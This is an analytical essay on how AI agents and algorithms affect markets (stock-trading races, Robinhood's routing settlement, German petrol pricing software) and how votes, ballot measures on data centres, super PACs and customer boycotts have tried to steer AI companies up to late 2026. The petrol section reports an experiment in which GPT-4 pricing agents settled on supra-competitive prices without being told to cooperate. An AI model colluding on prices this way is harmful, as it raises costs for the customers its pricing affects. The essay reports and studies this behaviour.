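Computers took over most stock trading well over a decade ago, and ordinary investors mostly gained. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began publishing price quotes automatically, which made trading by computer much easier. It switched different groups of shares at different times, so Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld could compare shares that had switched with those that hadn't. Investors pay the gap between a share's buying and selling prices every time they trade, and the researchers found that this gap narrowed for large companies.

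But trading computers also compete in ways that don't help investors. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at £10.00, and news arrives that makes it worth £10.02. The dealer's computer tries to cancel the offer before other computers can accept it. If one of them buys first, the dealer loses 2p on each share. Dealers expect to lose some of these races, so they charge everyone slightly more.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured this cost using London Stock Exchange records from 2015, which, unlike public data, included failed attempts to trade. A typical large company's shares had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, though the average was around 80 millionths. They accounted for around a fifth of all trading, and six firms won more than 80% of them. Ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by about 17%. The races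 cost only about £4 for every £100,000 traded, but that would add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Shopping agents that accept the first offer would lead to the same kind of race. Businesses would spend money to answer a few thousandths of a second sooner, and customers would eventually pay for it. Budish and others have proposed that stock exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them all at once, so that being slightly faster brings no advantage. An online marketplace could do much the same by making agents wait a minute before they accept an offer, a delay few buyers would mind for a purchase such as a sofa.

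Share trading also shows how a regulator can catch a disloyal agent. American brokers must seek the best available terms for their customers. Robinhood, a broker that charged no commission, earned much of its income from trading firms that paid to handle its customers' orders. In 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Robinhood's customers had received worse prices than other brokers' customers, which cost them $34.1 million even after subtracting the commissions they had saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

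The regulator could calculate that loss because every share of a company is the same and exchanges record the best price at each moment. To do the same for a sofa or a holiday, an auditor would have to know what the buyer wanted, what else was on sale that day and how much the buyer would have liked the alternatives. Investors' orders are also unusually easy to pass on, since a request for 100 shares at the lowest price contains nearly all the information a machine needs to carry it out.

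### When the sellers' software takes over

Petrol is almost as uniform as shares, and German drivers can compare prices better than most shoppers. Since 2013, petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public authority, and free apps show drivers the cheapest station nearby. Economists who expect a "Coasean singularity" hope that agents will help markets mainly by making comparison easy. If they are right, this market had much of the benefit before agents existed.

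Around 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt software that sets prices automatically. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied how this affected profit margins. They had no list of which stations used the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly started to change prices more often and react to rivals faster. In the 2020 version of their study, margins didn't rise at stations without a nearby competitor, or where only one of two competing stations adopted the software. Where both adopted it, margins rose by 28%, beginning about a year later.

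The stations didn't need to agree on anything. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day and earn 10 cents a litre, or €100 a day. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes half of its rival's customers before the rival reacts, it sells 1,500 litres, earning 8 cents on each, and makes €120 that day. But if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the station still sells 1,000 litres and makes €80. Once both stations have fast software, neither gains by cutting prices. The delay of about a year suggests that the software, or the people adjusting it, took time to learn this.

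Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had the software, so they may have misclassified some. Other things could also have changed over the period in which they compared the two stations' margins. But they found no increase at stations without competitors, which makes it hard to attribute the increase elsewhere to lower costs or better demand forecasts, since those should have helped all stations. Language models can learn similar behaviour. In experiments that Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer published in 2024, pricing agents running on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate.

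An agent that found the cheapest petrol for every driver wouldn't give stations a reason to cut prices, because rivals' software tracks the same public prices and can match any cut. The agent might do better by bargaining in private. If it acted for 500 drivers, it could offer a month of their business to whichever station secretly bid the lowest price. Rivals' software can't match a discount it can't detect, so cutting prices would be profitable again. The drivers would have to let the agent commit them to one station for a month, and trust that its provider wasn't taking a payment from that station.

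## Are people using votes and purchases to steer AI itself?

People can try to steer AI before AI agents make most decisions. AI companies still need customers and places to build, and governments still need citizens' work and taxes. If votes and purchases can't steer AI now, they are unlikely to do so once those needs are gone.

### What people want and what became law

In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. About 80% said yes, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center report that April, 58% worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 64% expected AI to leave fewer jobs in 20 years.

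People have got some of the AI regulation they asked for. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have kept states from regulating AI for years. California and New York then passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But those laws mostly require disclosure, and neither protects jobs. The Next Web reported that the main federal safety bill was still before Congress in October 2026.

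A gap like this is normal. Gilens and Page found that even very popular changes to American policy failed more often than not, in a period long before anyone lobbied for AI companies. People can also want safety rules without caring enough to change their vote over them.

### Local bans

Voters have had far more success with data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby (Fortune, 2025). In an NBC News exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, 76% of voters opposed having one in their community (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The polls surveyed different groups and worded their questions differently, but opinion has clearly soured.

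The first local votes came in the spring. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed requiring voter approval for large tax-financing districts, which can help pay for data centres (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)). In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% for a data centre ban, which stopped at least one project that was close to construction (CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026)).

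*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of 47 local measures on data centres on 3 November, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Ballotpedia, which tracks American ballots, counted 40 out of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Voters overturned the rezoning with about 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Piqua, also in Ohio, voters removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre.

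Many of these voters may have wanted AI companies to build somewhere else. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Ohioans seem to want more than a different location. In a Bowling Green State University poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71% favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

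Politicians started to change their positions before the election. Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Greg Abbott of Texas had courted data centres, but by August both were tightening the rules while their opponents attacked them over the issue (Levy, 2026, *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*). In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium, which paused new projects needing more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). By December, a stricter bill was on its way to her for signature (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Maine's governor vetoed a similar moratorium, and MultiState, a lobbying firm that tracks state laws, links that veto to the spread of local ballot measures. Seven of November's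 measures were pauses in Maine, and all passed.

The country's two largest school districts have also moved quickly to restrict AI. In September 2026, New York City banned students from using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported. Neither district waited for strong evidence. A Stanford review that November found only 52 studies, out of 1,686 papers, that could test whether AI causes students to learn more or less. A school board can change classroom rules without asking an AI company or Congress, but it can't do much about the chatbot on a student's phone at home.

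### Did AI decide the midterms?

Several candidates who campaigned against data centres won important races. Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium, unseated Governor Abbott in Texas, although six weeks earlier he had told regulators to stop issuing data centre permits. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio."

But Democrats won almost everywhere, and voters had other reasons to be angry. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but about 90% said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

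Even the 56% may be too high, because people readily agree that an issue mattered when a pollster brings it up. The polling company TrueDot tested this in October by randomly splitting its sample. When it asked only how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced people's votes, 57% said "a lot" or "some". When it first asked whether those positions had any influence, only 33% gave one of those answers. OpenAI paid for the poll and may have preferred the lower number, but the random split makes the effect of the wording hard to dismiss. Only 3% in the same poll named data centres as their most important issue.

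Georgia offers better evidence, because its voters elect the commission that decides what power companies may charge, so people angry about their bills can vote against the officials responsible. Republicans had controlled the commission for about thirty years, but Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 and a third in 2026, after campaigns about data centres and rising electricity bills (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

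### What the AI industry's money bought

The industry tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that these groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The other, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

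The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it wasn't obvious that Leading the Future had gained a friendlier nominee.

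After that, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. In one exception, groups linked to Leading the Future spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) notes in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. But Public First also backed losing candidates.

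These results don't show how many votes the money changed. A candidate in a safe seat would have won without it, and one who lost might have lost by more. It also competed with other advertising. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television adverts that mentioned data centres, nearly five times AI super PACs' total spending. Still, the industry didn't frighten politicians into silence, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

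### When voters blame something else

Data centres are unusual in giving people something specific to vote against. Voters reacted differently to earlier automation, which gave them nothing so specific to oppose. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied how industrial robots affected voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They couldn't rely on people's current jobs, because robots might already have pushed some of them out of better ones. Instead, they estimated which job each person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily a machine could do that job, and how fast the person's country was installing robots.

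People who were more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after researchers accounted for other causes such as globalisation and hostility to immigrants. Those parties campaigned mostly on immigration and national identity, and hardly mentioned robots. In the United States, Nicole Wu (2022) found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more opposed to free trade and immigration. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if robots had spread less in the preceding years.

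These voters' choices showed that something had gone wrong, and they changed governments, or at least party systems. But tariffs and border walls don't stop robots from replacing workers. Voters could also back policies that miss the cause when AI replaces workers, especially if companies quietly stop hiring office staff, which leaves protesters without an obvious target. In 2026, TrueDot found that people's main worry about data centres was electricity bills (23%), ahead of harm from AI itself (15%). A politician who kept bills down might satisfy many of them without changing anything about AI.

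This weakens the case that the resistance predicted by Jedlička would redirect AI, because angry voters may well organise and still demand the wrong remedy.

### Cancelling ChatGPT

Customers have made AI companies change their products within days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, that some users had grown attached to. They complained and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers almost at once. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o again, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and did not reverse the decision.

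A larger customer protest began the same month. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel their subscriptions, partly because Brockman had given $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump. Then OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, hours after the government cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at about four times the previous day's rate, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart.

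Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI employees and other critics were also complaining, so the change can't be attributed to customers alone. The uninstall figure is weak evidence of lasting losses, since it covers one day and a person can delete an app without cancelling a subscription.

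The boycott had one big advantage, since Claude was a close substitute and just as easy to download. But OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users at the time and only about 50 million paying subscribers, so roughly 17 out of 18 users paid nothing. Losing a free user mainly saved the company computing costs, although it had begun showing adverts to some of them. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so a boycott by households would barely affect it.

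The language-learning company Duolingo had a similar experience. In April 2025, its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. After an outcry on social media, von Ahn said he didn't see AI as replacing the company's employees, but Duolingo changed its public statements about AI much more than its use of AI. Daily users still grew 40% in the year to the second quarter, but this was at the bottom of the company's forecast range, which von Ahn blamed partly on the backlash.

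### President Trump and the race with China

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Within three weeks, he had signed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies and announced an AI task force. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

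Public pressure could explain this. Trump softened in the last weeks of a campaign in which his party was losing ground, around the time Abbott was halting permits. He hardened again after the election. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Trump can't run for a third term, so the timing also fits Barro's final-term problem, though a few remarks over two months are weak evidence.

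There are other good explanations. AI agents had broken into computer systems that summer, including Australia's Medicare portal, which gave any president a security reason to act. AI companies may also have preferred promises they had helped write over laws written by others. If Trump had mainly wanted to please voters, the obvious concession was on data centres, where three quarters of them agreed. But that November he said, "We're going to fight very hard for the data centers, because we're leading China," as quoted in *AI’s blue state reckoning is growing* (Hem, 2026). Voter pressure probably affected what Trump said about AI safety more than it affected his plans for building AI.

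States are more likely to act. Of the 34 governors whose victories were clear by the day after the election, 32 supported tighter rules for data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). These are still only promises, and in Texas the legislative session that could make them law ends in mid-2027. But AI companies took them seriously. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. The commitments cover how it develops data centres but don't restrict what it trains in them.

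Voters might still slow AI development without intending to. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned US data centre capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres. Reuters listed the Democrats' victory among the reasons for a sharp fall in technology shares that week, along with doubts about financing and profits. AI companies depend on investors to pay for construction, so a vote that worries investors can affect these companies even if they would otherwise ignore voters.

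However, companies can move their projects. Suppose they planned 100 data centres, 45 of them in those states. If restrictions stopped 20 and the companies built 15 of those elsewhere, only 5 would be lost. A national moratorium would close off the other states, but companies could still build abroad, and the fear of helping China would be strongest. Only 16% of the newly elected members of Congress whom Data Center Watch tracked support a ban or moratorium at any level of government, and Trump could veto a national one.
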